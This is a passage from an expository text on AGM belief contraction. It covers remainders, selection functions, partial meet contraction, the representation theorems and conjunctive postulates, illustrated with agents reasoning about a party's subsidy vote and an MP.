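# Selection functions and entrenchment orderings in AGM belief contraction

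## Belief sets and the problem of giving up a belief

Belief revision theory is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. The standard model is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In this theory, an agent can add a belief, give one up, or accept a belief that conflicts with its old ones and remove enough of those to stay consistent.

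Giving up a belief is hard because an agent who stops believing one thing must usually also stop believing other things that imply it, and there is often more than one way to do that. AGM theorists use two devices to represent this choice. A selection function picks among the largest parts of the old beliefs that the agent could keep. An ordering called epistemic entrenchment ranks individual beliefs by how readily the agent would give them up. Both devices need a precise account of what a body of beliefs is and what it means to remove something from it.

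### Belief sets and the ways to change them

In the AGM theory, belief is all or nothing. An agent believes a sentence, disbelieves it by believing its negation, or suspends judgment (Huber 2013, *Belief Revision I*). Unlike the rival theory of subjective probability, AGM does not use degrees of confidence, so a set of sentences is enough to represent what the agent believes at a given moment. The sentences come from a formal language with the usual connectives: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if).

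For any set A of sentences, Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Every member of A is in Cn(A), adding premises to A never removes a consequence, and taking consequences a second time yields nothing new. Cn(A) includes everything that follows from A in classical truth-functional logic. Cn is also compact, so whatever follows from an infinite set follows from some finite subset of it. A belief set is a set K of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K).

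No real person's beliefs are closed under logical consequence. If they were, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also have to believe that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, along with infinitely many other sentences that nobody has ever considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) adopts the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that a belief set consists of what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent actually believes all of it. On this reading, the theory is about which commitments an agent should drop, so the fact that real people lose track of their commitments is no objection to it.

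Expansion is the easy operation. To expand K by p, we add p and close the result under consequence, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Logic alone determines the result. But if K contains ¬p, then K+p is inconsistent, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it contains every sentence of the language.

Contraction, written K÷p, removes p from K, with whatever else must go, and adds nothing. Revision, written K\*p, adds p while keeping the result consistent (so long as p itself is consistent). Levi proposed that revision is really the other two operations in sequence, and the equation that expresses this is the Levi identity:

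K\*p = (K÷¬p) + p

An agent revises by p by first removing ¬p and then adding p. An agent who believed ¬p and added p first would end up with the inconsistent belief set, the whole language, from which no one could tell what the agent had believed before. Removing ¬p first avoids this. Huber describes contraction as the hard part of revision. The Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K\*¬p), defines contraction in terms of revision, so an agent who gives up p keeps exactly those old beliefs that would survive learning that p is false. Since each operation can be defined from the other, a theorist can start with either.

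### From repealed laws to abandoned beliefs

Levi posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s and supplied much of its formal framework, but the AGM construction grew out of questions about law. In the early 1970s Alchourrón and his colleague Eugenio Bulygin began asking what happens to a legal code when an authority repeals one of its norms. Deleting the norm may not be enough, because it may still follow from the norms that remain. Some of those must then be removed too, and the repeal may not determine which ones.

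Alchourrón put the problem to Makinson, whom he had met in the late 1960s after a lecture Makinson gave while on holiday in Argentina. By his own recollection, quoted in Carnota and Rodríguez's *Carlos Alchourrón y la Inteligencia Artificial*, Makinson first responded that the plurality of outcomes is an unfortunate fact of life and that "logic cannot adjudicate between the different possibilities". He was right, and nothing in the theory contradicts him. But the two came to think that there might still be principles every repeal should satisfy, and a systematic way to generate all the possible repeals. In their first joint paper, in 1981, they imagined a judge applying a code after an ambiguous repeal, and used a ranking of the norms to narrow the outcomes to one.

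By the next year they had seen that the problem extended beyond norms. They replaced the term "derogation" with "contraction" and sent the new paper to the journal *Theoria*, whose editor was Gärdenfors. He had reached the same formal questions while looking for a foundation for the logic of conditional sentences, but he had a list of postulates for rational change where they had explicit constructions. He also treated revision as the basic operation, whereas they started from contraction. Makinson remembered the three of them settling which operation to treat as basic "more or less by a vote of two to one".

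Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson then proved in their joint paper, *On the logic of theory change* (1985), that a broad class of the constructions matches Gärdenfors's postulates exactly. Computer scientists, who had been writing programs to update databases without much general theory, took up the model within a few years. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a recent survey, still treats it as the dominant approach.

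### Two beliefs, four worlds

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what Makinson meant. Let p be "the party backs the subsidy" and q be "Ms Smith, its MP, votes for it". The agent believes both, so K = Cn({p, q}). Suppose the language has no other basic sentences.

A possible world is a complete and consistent way for things to be; formally, it is a consistent set of sentences to which nothing more can be added without contradiction. Here there are four:

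- w1: the party backs the subsidy and Ms Smith votes for it.
- w2: the party backs it and she does not vote for it.
- w3: the party does not back it and she votes for it.
- w4: the party does not back it and she does not vote for it.

The worlds the agent considers possible, written [K], are those in which everything in K is true. Here the only such world is w1, so K contains exactly the sentences of this language that are true in w1. K has eight sentences if logically equivalent sentences count as one.

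| Sentence in K | In words | True in |
|---|---|---|
| p∧q | The party backs it and she votes for it | w1 |
| p | The party backs it | w1, w2 |
| q | She votes for it | w1, w3 |
| p↔q | She votes for it if and only if the party backs it | w1, w4 |
| p∨q | The party backs it or she votes for it | w1, w2, w3 |
| q→p | If she votes for it, the party backs it | w1, w2, w4 |
| p→q | If the party backs it, she votes for it | w1, w3, w4 |
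| ⊤ | Any logical truth | all four |

Now suppose the agent gives up p. Removing p alone is not enough, because p∧q implies it. So p∧q must go too, which leaves six sentences. None of these implies p by itself, but some combinations do. The agent can keep p→q and ⊤ in any case. The other four sentences form two pairs, q with p∨q, and p↔q with q→p, and any sentence from one pair together with any sentence from the other implies p. For example, p∨q and q→p together imply p, because either p is true or q is, and if q is true then so is p. The agent can therefore keep either pair, but not sentences from both.

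The general notion behind this is that of a remainder. A remainder of K by p is a subset of K that does not imply p and that is as large as possible, in the sense that adding any further sentence of K to it would bring p back. The set of all such remainders is written K⊥p. In the example:

- K⊥p contains Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q).
- K⊥(p∧q) contains Cn(p), Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q), because any two of p, q and p↔q together imply p∧q.
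- K⊥(p∨q) contains only Cn(p↔q). The sentences p∧q, p, q and p∨q each imply p∨q and must go, and the four that remain are together harmless.

The number of options the agent has depends on which belief it gives up. It has one option for p∨q and three for p∧q. In the limiting case where p is not in K, the only remainder is K itself. In the other limiting case, where p is a logical truth, there are no remainders because every set implies p.

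Cn(q) is true in w1 and w3, and Cn(p↔q) is true in w1 and w4. Each remainder adds exactly one world to those the agent considers possible, and the abandoned sentence is false in that world.

For any belief set K containing p, the remainders are exactly the sets obtained by taking a world where p is false and keeping the sentences of K that are true in it. To prove this, let w be a world where p is false, and let S be the set of sentences of K that are true in w. S does not imply p, since p is false in w. If c is a sentence of K that is false in w, then c→p is in K (because p is) and true in w (because c is false there), so c→p is in S and adding c would make S imply p. S is therefore a remainder. Conversely, any remainder does not imply p, so its members are all true together in some world w where p is false. The remainder is then a subset of the set S for that world, and since it is as large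 as possible, it equals S.

It remains to show that w is the only world outside [K] in which every sentence of the remainder is true. Let v be any other world outside [K]. Some sentence a of K is false in v, and some sentence b is true in w but false in v. Then a∨b is in K and true in w, so it belongs to the remainder, but it is false in v.

Choosing a remainder of K by p therefore means choosing one way for p to be false, and no ranking of these ways follows from logic.

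### Abe and Bob

Abe and Bob have the same belief set K, and both learn that the party will not back the subsidy (¬p). By the Levi identity, each first removes p and then adds ¬p. When Abe removes p, he keeps q, so he ends with Cn({¬p, q}) and believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy against her party. Bob keeps p↔q instead, so he ends with Cn({¬p, ¬q}) and believes that she will not vote for it.

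Abe and Bob start with the same beliefs and receive the same news, but they draw opposite conclusions, and neither has made a mistake in logic. Perhaps Abe heard Ms Smith promise her vote, while Bob only inferred it from her habit of voting with the party. That would make both responses sensible, but K contains q and p↔q in both cases, with no information about what either belief rests on. One reaction is to replace closed sets with a belief base, a short list of basic beliefs. The AGM reaction is to keep the belief set and add what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "selection mechanism". Abe's gives q priority over p↔q, and Bob's has the opposite priorities.

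### The six basic postulates

Even if logic does not determine the outcome of a contraction, there may be conditions that any acceptable outcome should meet. Gärdenfors proposed six basic ones.

1. *Closure*: K÷p = Cn(K÷p). The result is again a belief set.
2. *Success*: if p is not a logical truth, then p is not in K÷p. Whatever can go does go when the agent contracts by it.
3. *Inclusion*: K÷p ⊆ K. The agent acquires no new beliefs.
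4. *Vacuity*: if p is not in K, then K÷p = K. There is nothing to remove, so nothing changes.
5. *Extensionality*: if p and r are logically equivalent, then K÷p = K÷r. The wording of the abandoned belief makes no difference. (Abe and Bob relied on this in passing, when they removed p where the Levi identity strictly calls for ¬¬p.)
6. *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p. If the agent removes p and then adds it again, every original belief comes back.

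Philosophers have questioned several of these postulates. An agent might refuse to withdraw certain sentences that are not logical truths, which would violate success. People also mostly stop believing something because they have learned something else, and the new information should presumably be among their beliefs afterwards, which would violate inclusion. This objection seems to me less serious if contraction is only the first step of a revision, since the new information is then added in the second step. Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the field.

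Recovery is also the only one of the six postulates that prevents wholesale losses when p is among the agent's beliefs. In the example, eight belief sets are subsets of K, one for each sentence in the table, and six of them do not imply p. As results of contracting K by p, all six satisfy closure, success and inclusion, and vacuity does not apply because p is in K. One of the six is Cn(∅), which contains only logical truths. So an agent who responded to doubts about the party's position by giving up every substantive belief would violate none of these four postulates.

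Recovery rules out Cn(∅), because adding p to it gives Cn(p), which does not contain q. It rules out Cn(p∨q) and Cn(q→p) for the same reason. All three sets allow w2, the world where the party backs the subsidy and Ms Smith does not vote for it, and adding p back eliminates w3 and w4 but not w2. Recovery leaves Cn(q), which is Abe's result, Cn(p↔q), which is Bob's, and Cn(p→q), which is the result of a more cautious agent who keeps only what Abe and Bob both keep.

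## Selection functions and partial meet contraction

In the AGM theory, the difference between Abe and Bob lies in their selection functions. A selection function, written γ, takes the set of remainders K⊥p and picks out the ones the agent considers most worth keeping. It has to meet two conditions:

- If K⊥p has any members, then γ(K⊥p) is a non-empty subset of K⊥p.
- If K⊥p is empty, then γ(K⊥p) = {K}.

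The agent keeps exactly what all the selected remainders have in common:

K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

Alchourrón and colleagues called this partial meet contraction, because it takes the intersection (or "meet") of part of K⊥p.

The second condition covers the case where p is a logical truth. No agent can stop being committed to a logical truth, so the definition leaves K unchanged. K also stays the same when p is not in K, because γ then has to select K itself. The agent therefore has a choice only when p is in K and is not a logical truth.

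### Abe, Bob and Carol

In the example of the party and the subsidy, K⊥p has two members, Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q). A selection function can pick either or both, so there are three ways to give up p. Abe and Bob pick one remainder each. Suppose a third agent, Carol, has the same beliefs but sees no reason to rank either Ms Smith's promise or her party loyalty above the other. Carol selects both remainders.

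| Agent | Remainders selected | K÷p | Beliefs after learning ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | Cn(q) | Cn(q) | Cn({¬p, q}) |
| Bob | Cn(p↔q) | Cn(p↔q) | Cn({¬p, ¬q}) |
| Carol | both | Cn(p→q) | Cn(¬p) |

Carol keeps two of her original eight sentences, while Abe and Bob keep four each. When she learns that the party will not back the subsidy, p→q adds no information, since it already follows from ¬p. She ends up with no opinion about how Ms Smith will vote, which seems right in her position.

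Carol adds both Abe's w3 and Bob's w4 to the worlds she considers possible. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent gives up a belief p that could be false by adding at least one world where p is false and no world where p is true.

It may seem odd that Carol picks two remainders as the best and then ends up with neither. Hansson (2017), in *Descriptor Revision*, asks whether it is plausible to select first and intersect afterwards. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, points out that one could defend the intersection as a rule for resolving ties, although researchers in the AGM tradition have not usually done so. This defence seems good for beliefs, even if it would be poor for most other choices. A diner who cannot decide between soup and salad gains nothing by ordering only what the two have in common, but someone torn between two opinions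 can suspend judgment, which is what the intersection amounts to.

### Why not keep as much as possible?

An agent who selects two remainders loses more information than necessary. According to Arló-Costa, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson began from a principle of informational economy, under which a contraction should lose as little information as possible. Applied literally, the principle requires Carol to pick one remainder and keep all of it. An operation that always does this is a maxichoice contraction. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied such operations before they worked with Gärdenfors.

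Maxichoice contraction causes trouble when the agent uses it to revise. Suppose p is in K, let M be a remainder of K by p, and let r be any sentence. K contains both p∨r and p∨¬r, because p implies each of them, and M must contain at least one of the two. If M lacks p∨r, then adding p∨r to M would make it imply p, because M is as large as possible. So M implies (p∨r)→p, and therefore r→p, which is equivalent to p∨¬r. A remainder of a belief set contains every sentence it implies, because adding such a sentence could not make it imply p, so p∨¬r is in M.

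Suppose the agent then adds ¬p. Together with ¬p, the sentence p∨r implies r, and p∨¬r implies ¬r, so either way the agent now believes either r or ¬r. Since r could be any sentence, an agent who revises by ¬p in this way ends up with an opinion on every sentence.

Abe and Bob do not seem to suffer from this, but that is only because their language is so small. K already settled every question that the language could express. Add one more basic sentence r, "it will rain on the day of the vote", and suppose that Abe has no view about it, so that K is still Cn({p, q}). There are now four worlds where p is false, and therefore four remainders. Two of them contain q:

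- Cn({q, p∨r})
- Cn({q, p∨¬r})

If Abe selects only one remainder, say Cn({q, p∨r}), then on learning that the party will not back the subsidy he will conclude that it is going to rain, even though he had no opinion about the weather before and has been told nothing about it since. If he selects both, their intersection is Cn(q), so he keeps his belief about Ms Smith and still has no opinion about the rain. So even though Abe knows exactly which belief he wants to keep, he has to select more than one remainder once there is something he has no opinion about.

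At the other extreme is full meet contraction, in which the agent always selects every remainder. As the previous section showed, each remainder consists of the sentences of K that are true in some particular world where p is false. A sentence of K therefore belongs to all the remainders just when it is true in every world where p is false, that is, when it follows from ¬p. So, for any p in K that could be false:

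K÷p = K ∩ Cn(¬p)

If the agent now adds ¬p, the revised belief set is Cn(¬p), which contains only the logical consequences of ¬p.

Suppose Carol also believes s, "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". Some world makes both p and s false, so some remainder lacks s. If she selects every remainder, she will give up her belief about *Hamlet* because of a doubt about steel subsidies. She will keep only p→s, the claim that if the party backs the subsidy then Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, which is redundant once she has added ¬p. Selecting every remainder did her no harm in the two-sentence language, since her beliefs were all about the party and Ms Smith. In the larger language, she should leave out the remainders that lack s.

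Partial meet contraction covers both extremes and everything in between, but it needs a different justification from maxichoice. As Arló-Costa says, informational economy cannot be the motive, because an agent who selects several remainders could always have lost less by selecting only one. In the rain example, Abe selects two remainders because he has no reason to favour either, and the postulates do not cover reasons of this kind.

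### Conditionals that always survive

If r is any sentence in K, then p→r is in every remainder of K by p, so contraction by p keeps p→r whichever remainders the agent selects.

To prove this, let M be a remainder of K by p. The sentence p→r is in K, because r is in K and implies it. Suppose p→r were not in M. Then M and p→r together would imply p, so M would imply (p→r)→p. This sentence implies p, because if p were false, p→r would be true (a conditional with a false antecedent is true in classical logic), and (p→r)→p would be false, with a true antecedent and a false consequent. M would therefore imply p, which no remainder of K by p does. So p→r is in M.

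The step from (p→r)→p to p is Peirce's law. It holds in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, so the lemma depends on Cn being classical.

Recovery follows. For any sentence r the agent originally believed, p→r is in every remainder, so it is in the intersection of the selected remainders, K÷p. When the agent adds p again, p and p→r imply r. In the example, Abe, Bob and Carol all keep p→q, so each will believe q again if they come to believe p again.

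This argument shows that every selection function γ yields recovery, because the conditionals are already in all the remainders. Critics of recovery, who cite cases where a belief should not come back, therefore cannot repair partial meet contraction by choosing γ more carefully. They have to give the agent something other than remainders to choose from, or change what it does with the ones it selects. Hansson likewise considers it a crucial question whether the AGM theory applies selection to the right objects.

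### The representation theorem

Recovery is one of the six basic postulates, and partial meet contraction satisfies the other five as well. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the match is exact:

*An operation ÷ on a belief set K is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies closure, success, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality and recovery.*

The postulates state conditions on the result of a contraction, while γ specifies a procedure for producing that result. According to the theorem, anyone who accepts all six postulates must also accept that contraction can be carried out this way.

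Both directions of the proof use the upper bound property: if a subset D of K does not imply p, then some remainder of K by p includes all of D. To build such a remainder, one keeps adding sentences of K to D as long as the result does not imply p. This may take infinitely many steps, but the union of the growing series of sets still does not imply p, because Cn is compact. If the union implied p, then finitely many of its members would imply p, and a single set in the series would already contain all of them. Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory, then gives a maximal subset of K that includes D and does not imply p.

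Going from the construction to the postulates is the easier direction:

- *Closure*: each remainder is closed under consequence, and so is any intersection of closed sets.
- *Inclusion*: each remainder is a subset of K.
- *Vacuity*: if p is not in K, then K is the only remainder, so γ selects K.
- *Success*: if p is not a logical truth, the empty set does not imply p, so by the upper bound property there is at least one remainder. None of the selected remainders contains p, so their intersection does not contain it either.
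- *Extensionality*: equivalent sentences have the same remainders, and γ gives one answer for each set of remainders.
- *Recovery*: this follows from the lemma on conditionals.

### From the postulates back to γ

For the other direction, suppose that someone hands over an operation ÷ that satisfies the six postulates, with no explanation of how it works. The task is to find a selection function that would produce it. The proof lets γ select every remainder that includes the known result:

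γ(K⊥p) = {X ∈ K⊥p : K÷p ⊆ X}

If K⊥p is empty, γ(K⊥p) is {K}, as the definition requires. There are then three things to check.

*γ gives one answer for each set of remainders.* The formula mentions p, but γ is supposed to depend only on K⊥p. If two sentences p and r had the same remainders while K÷p and K÷r were different, the formula might give two answers to one question. Extensionality prevents this. Suppose p and r are both in K and K⊥p = K⊥r. If p did not imply r, then {p} would be a subset of K that does not imply r, and some remainder of K by r would contain p. That set could not be a remainder of K by p, so K⊥p and K⊥r would differ after all. Hence p implies r, and by the same argument r implies p. The two sentences are equivalent, so K÷p = K÷r by extensionality. (If p is not in K, then K⊥p is {K}. In that case r is not in K either, and by vacuity both contractions leave K unchanged.)

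*γ always selects something.* If p is not a logical truth, then K÷p does not imply p (by success and closure) and is a subset of K (by inclusion). By the upper bound property, some remainder therefore includes K÷p.

*The selected remainders share only the beliefs in K÷p.* Each one includes K÷p by definition, so their intersection does too. Let p be a belief in K that is not a logical truth, and let r be a belief the agent lost, meaning one in K but not in K÷p. To show that the intersection contains nothing more than K÷p, we need to find a selected remainder without r.

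By recovery, adding p to K÷p restores r, so p→r must be in K÷p. If adding r→p to K÷p gave a set that implied p, then K÷p would imply (r→p)→p, which is equivalent to p∨r. But p∨r and p→r together imply r, so r would be in K÷p, and it is not. The enlarged set therefore does not imply p. It is also a subset of K, because p implies r→p. By the upper bound property, some remainder X of K by p includes it. X includes K÷p, so γ selects X. Since r and r→p together imply p, r is not in X, so the intersection does not contain r.

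Two simple cases remain. If p is not in K, vacuity gives K÷p = K, which is what γ produces. If p is a logical truth, adding it to K÷p changes nothing, so K÷p = K by recovery and inclusion.

The example shows how the construction fails without recovery. For the agent who keeps only the logical truths, both remainders include Cn(∅), so γ selects both and returns Carol's result, which is larger than the agent's own. For an agent who keeps only Cn(p∨q), the only remainder that includes this set is Cn(q), so the construction returns Abe's result, which is also larger than the agent's. Both agents have given up more than any selection of remainders would remove.

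The theorem also determines which belief sets can result from giving up a particular p. Every partial meet result includes the full meet result and lies inside at least one remainder. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) adds the converse, that every belief set between the full meet result and some maxichoice result is the result of a partial meet contraction. This holds because such a set contains all the conditionals p→r and does not contain p, which is all that the last step of the proof uses. So an agent who starts with the full meet result, restores some further beliefs, and closes the set under consequence will satisfy the postulates as long as the resulting set does not contain p.

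Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Revision Theory*, checked all of this in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if it can verify every step, and proved all the theorems stated in the 1985 paper. Their version also separates the assumptions about logic that each postulate needs. Closure, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality hold for partial meet contraction under any consequence operation with the three basic properties of Cn. Recovery needs the classical connectives, and success needs compactness. Without compactness, K⊥p could be empty even though p is not a logical truth, and γ would then return K with p still in it.

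They also prove that an agent can add to its selection every other remainder that includes K÷p without changing the result. Different selection functions can therefore produce the same contraction if the language has infinitely many basic sentences. Suppose one agent selects every remainder of K by p and another selects all but one. Any sentence of K that is missing from the omitted remainder is false in the corresponding world. The sentence and p are also both false in other worlds, which differ from that one only in basic sentences that neither contains. The sentence is therefore missing from other remainders as well, and the two agents end up with the same beliefs.

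### Selecting by the sentence

A selection function takes the set K⊥p as its argument, not the sentence p. Garapa and Reis (2022), in *Generalized Partial Meet and Kernel Contractions*, propose applying it directly to the sentence, so that K÷p = ⋂γ(p). They consider this more natural, since the agent can go from the sentence to the selected remainders without first working out all of K⊥p. But the new definition alone would allow γ to treat equivalent sentences differently, so they have to add the condition that γ is extensional, meaning that it makes the same selection for equivalent sentences.

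On belief sets, extensional functions of this kind generate exactly the partial meet contractions. This is because two sentences in K have the same remainders only if they are equivalent, as the proof of the representation theorem shows. K⊥p therefore determines p up to equivalence, and extensional functions cannot distinguish equivalent sentences. Fouillard and colleagues use a sentence-based function with the same condition in their Isabelle proofs.

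The two definitions can give different results when the original set is not closed under consequence. Garapa and Reis give an example with this structure. Suppose a belief base contains only s and s→(t∧u). Giving up t means giving up one of these sentences, and so does giving up u, so t and u have the same remainders even though they are not equivalent. A standard selection function must therefore select the same remainders for both, while a sentence-based function can select different ones. Suppose s is "this timetable is current", t is "the bus leaves at nine" and u is "the ferry leaves at ten". An agent might know that printers often get the bus times wrong and that the ferry times change every season. If it gives up t, it may sensibly suspect a misprint and keep s. If it gives up u, it may suspect that the timetable is out of date and keep the conditional.

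Garapa and Reis suggest that in some settings γ might reasonably treat even equivalent sentences differently. They offer "John likes swimming" and "John does not dislike swimming" as a possible example. The example is unconvincing because these sentences are not equivalent. If John is indifferent to swimming, only the second is true.

### One form, many selections

The representation theorem fixes the form of the agent's choice, but it says nothing about the grounds for it. Even in the two-sentence language there is a great deal of freedom. Counting equivalent sentences once, K contains seven sentences that are not logical truths:

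- p∨q, q→p and p→q have one remainder each, so the agent has no choice about them.
- p, q and p↔q have two remainders each, which allows three selections for each sentence.
- p∧q has three remainders, which allows seven selections.

The postulates do not connect these selections, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 selection functions. In this small language, each produces a different contraction, and these 189 contractions are the only operations on K that satisfy the six postulates.

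Some of the 189 are hard to make sense of. An agent might select only Cn(q) when it gives up p, although Cn(p↔q) was also available. When it gives up p∧q, both are available again, along with Cn(p), and this time the agent might select only Cn(p↔q). Almeida and Casals say that the choice of γ encodes preferences among different ways of contracting, but it is hard to see what preference this agent could have. The six postulates still permit the reversal, and would even permit random selections, provided the agent kept to them. They constrain each contraction separately, except that equivalent sentences must give the same result. Excluding the reversal requires a condition relating the selections for different sentences, and the usual proposal is that γ should always pick the best remainders under a single preference relation.

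## Preferences among remainders

Dan has the same beliefs as Abe, Bob and Carol. When he gives up p∧q, he can choose from three remainders, Cn(p), Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q), and he selects Cn(q). He still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, but no longer believes that her party backs it. When he gives up p instead, Cn(p) is unavailable because it contains p. Cn(q) is still available, but Dan selects Cn(p↔q), so he stops believing that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy.

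Dan's contractions satisfy the six basic postulates, but his choices are inconsistent with each other. He favoured Cn(q) over Cn(p↔q) when there were three remainders, and the only change is that Cn(p), which he had not selected, is no longer one of them.

### A single preference relation

To exclude agents like Dan, AGM theorists derive all of an agent's selections from one relation R between remainders, where C R B means that B is at least as worth keeping as C. A selection function γ is relational if there is a relation R such that, for every sentence p with at least one remainder:

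γ(K⊥p) = {B ∈ K⊥p : C R B for every C ∈ K⊥p}

The agent selects the remainders that are at least as good, according to a relation R, as every other remainder available. R has to be the same for every sentence p being contracted. If R is also transitive, so that A R B and B R C together imply A R C, then the selection function γ is transitively relational, and so is the contraction it produces.

No relation R could produce Dan's choices. He selects Cn(q) from the three remainders of p∧q, so Cn(q) must be at least as good as itself and Cn(p↔q). That would make it one of the best remainders of p, so he would have to select it there too, but he does not.

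The definition also requires R to compare remainders. Arló-Costa notes that standard presentations usually leave out this requirement. When the agent gives up p↔q, the only remainders are Cn(p) and Cn(q). If R did not rank them either way, neither would count as best, and γ would select nothing. In a finite language, any two remainders of K are the only remainders of some sentence, so R has to compare every pair.

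Transitivity is a further demand. Suppose Eve, who also starts with K, judges remainders by two standards, perhaps simplicity and coherence, which are Arló-Costa's examples. Her two rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Simplicity: Cn(p), Cn(q), Cn(p↔q).
- Coherence: Cn(q), Cn(p↔q), Cn(p).

The only ranking common to both standards is that Cn(q) is better than Cn(p↔q). Eve rejects a remainder only when another available remainder is better by both standards, and she selects all the rest.

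| Sentence given up | Remainders Eve selects | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| p | Cn(q) | Cn(q) |
| q | Cn(p) and Cn(p↔q) | Cn(q→p) |
| p↔q | Cn(p) and Cn(q) | Cn(p∨q) |
| p∧q | Cn(p) and Cn(q) | Cn(p∨q) |

Eve is relational, because a relation that treats the two disputed pairs as ties gives exactly these selections. But the relation is not transitive, because it ranks Cn(p↔q) as high as Cn(p), and Cn(p) as high as Cn(q), but Cn(p↔q) below Cn(q).

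### Giving up a conjunction

Gärdenfors added two supplementary postulates that relate contraction by p∧q to contraction by p and by q. An agent who gives up p∧q must give up at least one of p and q. In *Belief Contraction in the Context of the General Theory of Rational Choice*, Rott (1993) describes the instruction to remove a conjunction as one to remove either conjunct, as the agent chooses.

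For any p in K, each remainder in K⊥p corresponds to a world where p is false. So for any p and q in K, K⊥(p∧q) is the union of K⊥p and K⊥q, because p∧q is false in exactly those worlds where p is false or q is false.

*Conjunctive overlap* is the condition that (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q). A belief that would survive giving up p and would also survive giving up q survives giving up p∧q.

*Conjunctive inclusion* is the postulate that if p is not in K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p. In other words, if the agent loses its belief in p when it gives up p∧q, it also loses every belief it would have lost by giving up p alone.

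Dan violates both conjunctive inclusion and conjunctive overlap. When he gives up p∧q, he loses p but keeps q, so conjunctive inclusion requires him to keep q when he gives up p alone, and he doesn't. He violates conjunctive overlap with q→p, the claim that if Ms Smith votes for the subsidy then the party backs it. He keeps q→p when he gives up p, since it follows from p↔q. He also keeps it when he gives up q, whatever he selects, because contraction by q keeps every conditional from q to an original belief. But he loses it when he gives up p∧q, since it does not follow from q.

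Eve satisfies conjunctive overlap but not conjunctive inclusion. When she gives up p∧q she loses q and keeps p∨q, although she would lose p∨q if she gave up q alone. Frank violates conjunctive overlap but satisfies conjunctive inclusion for these sentences. He keeps q when he gives up p, and p when he gives up q, so he keeps p∨q in both cases. But he loses p∨q when he gives up p∧q, because he then keeps only the logical truths. This satisfies conjunctive inclusion because Cn(∅) is a subset of every belief set.

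An agent who satisfies the basic postulates satisfies both supplementary ones just when it satisfies a single condition called conjunctive factoring. For all p and q, K÷(p∧q) must be equal to one of these:

- K÷p
- K÷q
- (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q)

Rott credits the equivalence to the original AGM paper. To derive factoring from the two postulates, suppose that p and q are both in K and that p∧q is not a logical truth. An agent that gives up p∧q must give up p or q. If it gives up both, then K÷(p∧q) is a subset of both K÷p and K÷q by conjunctive inclusion, and so equals their intersection by conjunctive overlap.

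Suppose instead that the agent loses p and keeps q. Conjunctive inclusion gives K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p. For the other direction, let r be any sentence in K÷p. The conditional q→r follows from r, so it is in K÷p, and it is in K÷q because contraction by q keeps all such conditionals. By conjunctive overlap, q→r is in K÷(p∧q). Since q is there too, so is r, and therefore K÷(p∧q) = K÷p. If the agent loses q and keeps p, the same argument gives K÷q. (The remaining cases, where p or q is not in K or p∧q is a logical truth, follow from the basic postulates.)

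Conversely, factoring implies conjunctive overlap, since all three permitted results include the intersection. Factoring also implies conjunctive inclusion. Since p∧q is equivalent to p∧(p→q), factoring applies to the pair p and p→q. Contraction by p→q keeps (p→q)→p, which implies p by Peirce's law. If contraction by p∧q removes p, the result therefore cannot be K÷(p→q). It must be K÷p or the intersection of K÷p with K÷(p→q), and both are subsets of K÷p.

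Factoring gives a quick way to test an agent. Dan's K÷(p∧q) is Cn(q), which contains q. His K÷p does not contain q, and no agent's K÷q does, so Cn(q) cannot be any of the three results that factoring permits.

### The second representation theorem

Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the supplementary postulates add exactly what a transitive preference adds:

*The transitively relational partial meet contractions on a belief set K are exactly the operations that obey conjunctive overlap and conjunctive inclusion as well as the six basic postulates.*

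Rott's version of the proof explains why these two postulates are the right ones. It treats contraction as a problem in the theory of rational choice, which economists developed to study when a person's choices can be explained by a stable preference. The remainders are the options, and each sentence the agent might give up comes with a menu, K⊥p. Two conditions on choice do most of the work:

- Chernoff's condition, which the economist Amartya Sen labels α: an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that includes it.
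- Arrow's condition, which Sen labels β+: if at least one option chosen from the large menu is on the smaller one, then everything chosen from the smaller menu is also chosen from the large one.

An agent that always chooses the best options under a transitive preference satisfies both Chernoff's condition and Arrow's. It satisfies Chernoff's because an option that is best on a large menu is still best on any smaller menu that contains it. For Arrow's, suppose X is best on the large menu and is also on the smaller one, and let Y be best on the smaller one. Y is at least as good as X, and X is at least as good as everything on the large menu, so by transitivity Y is also best on the large menu.

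Chernoff's condition implies conjunctive overlap. Suppose r is in both K÷p and K÷q. Any remainder that the agent selects from K⊥(p∧q) is in K⊥p or K⊥q. By Chernoff's condition, the agent would also select it from that smaller set, so the remainder contains r. Hence r is in K÷(p∧q).

Arrow's condition implies conjunctive inclusion. If p is not in K÷(p∧q), then some remainder the agent selects from K⊥(p∧q) lacks p and is therefore also in K⊥p. By Arrow's condition, the agent then selects from K⊥(p∧q) every remainder it selects from K⊥p. Any belief in all the remainders selected from K⊥(p∧q) is therefore in all those selected from K⊥p, so K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p.

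To derive a preference from the postulates, we start with the selection function from the first theorem, which selects every remainder that includes K÷p. The supplementary postulates ensure that this function satisfies Chernoff's and Arrow's conditions. We can then infer the agent's preferences from its choices, as economists do with shoppers. Remainder B is at least as good as remainder A if the agent selects B from some menu that also contains A.

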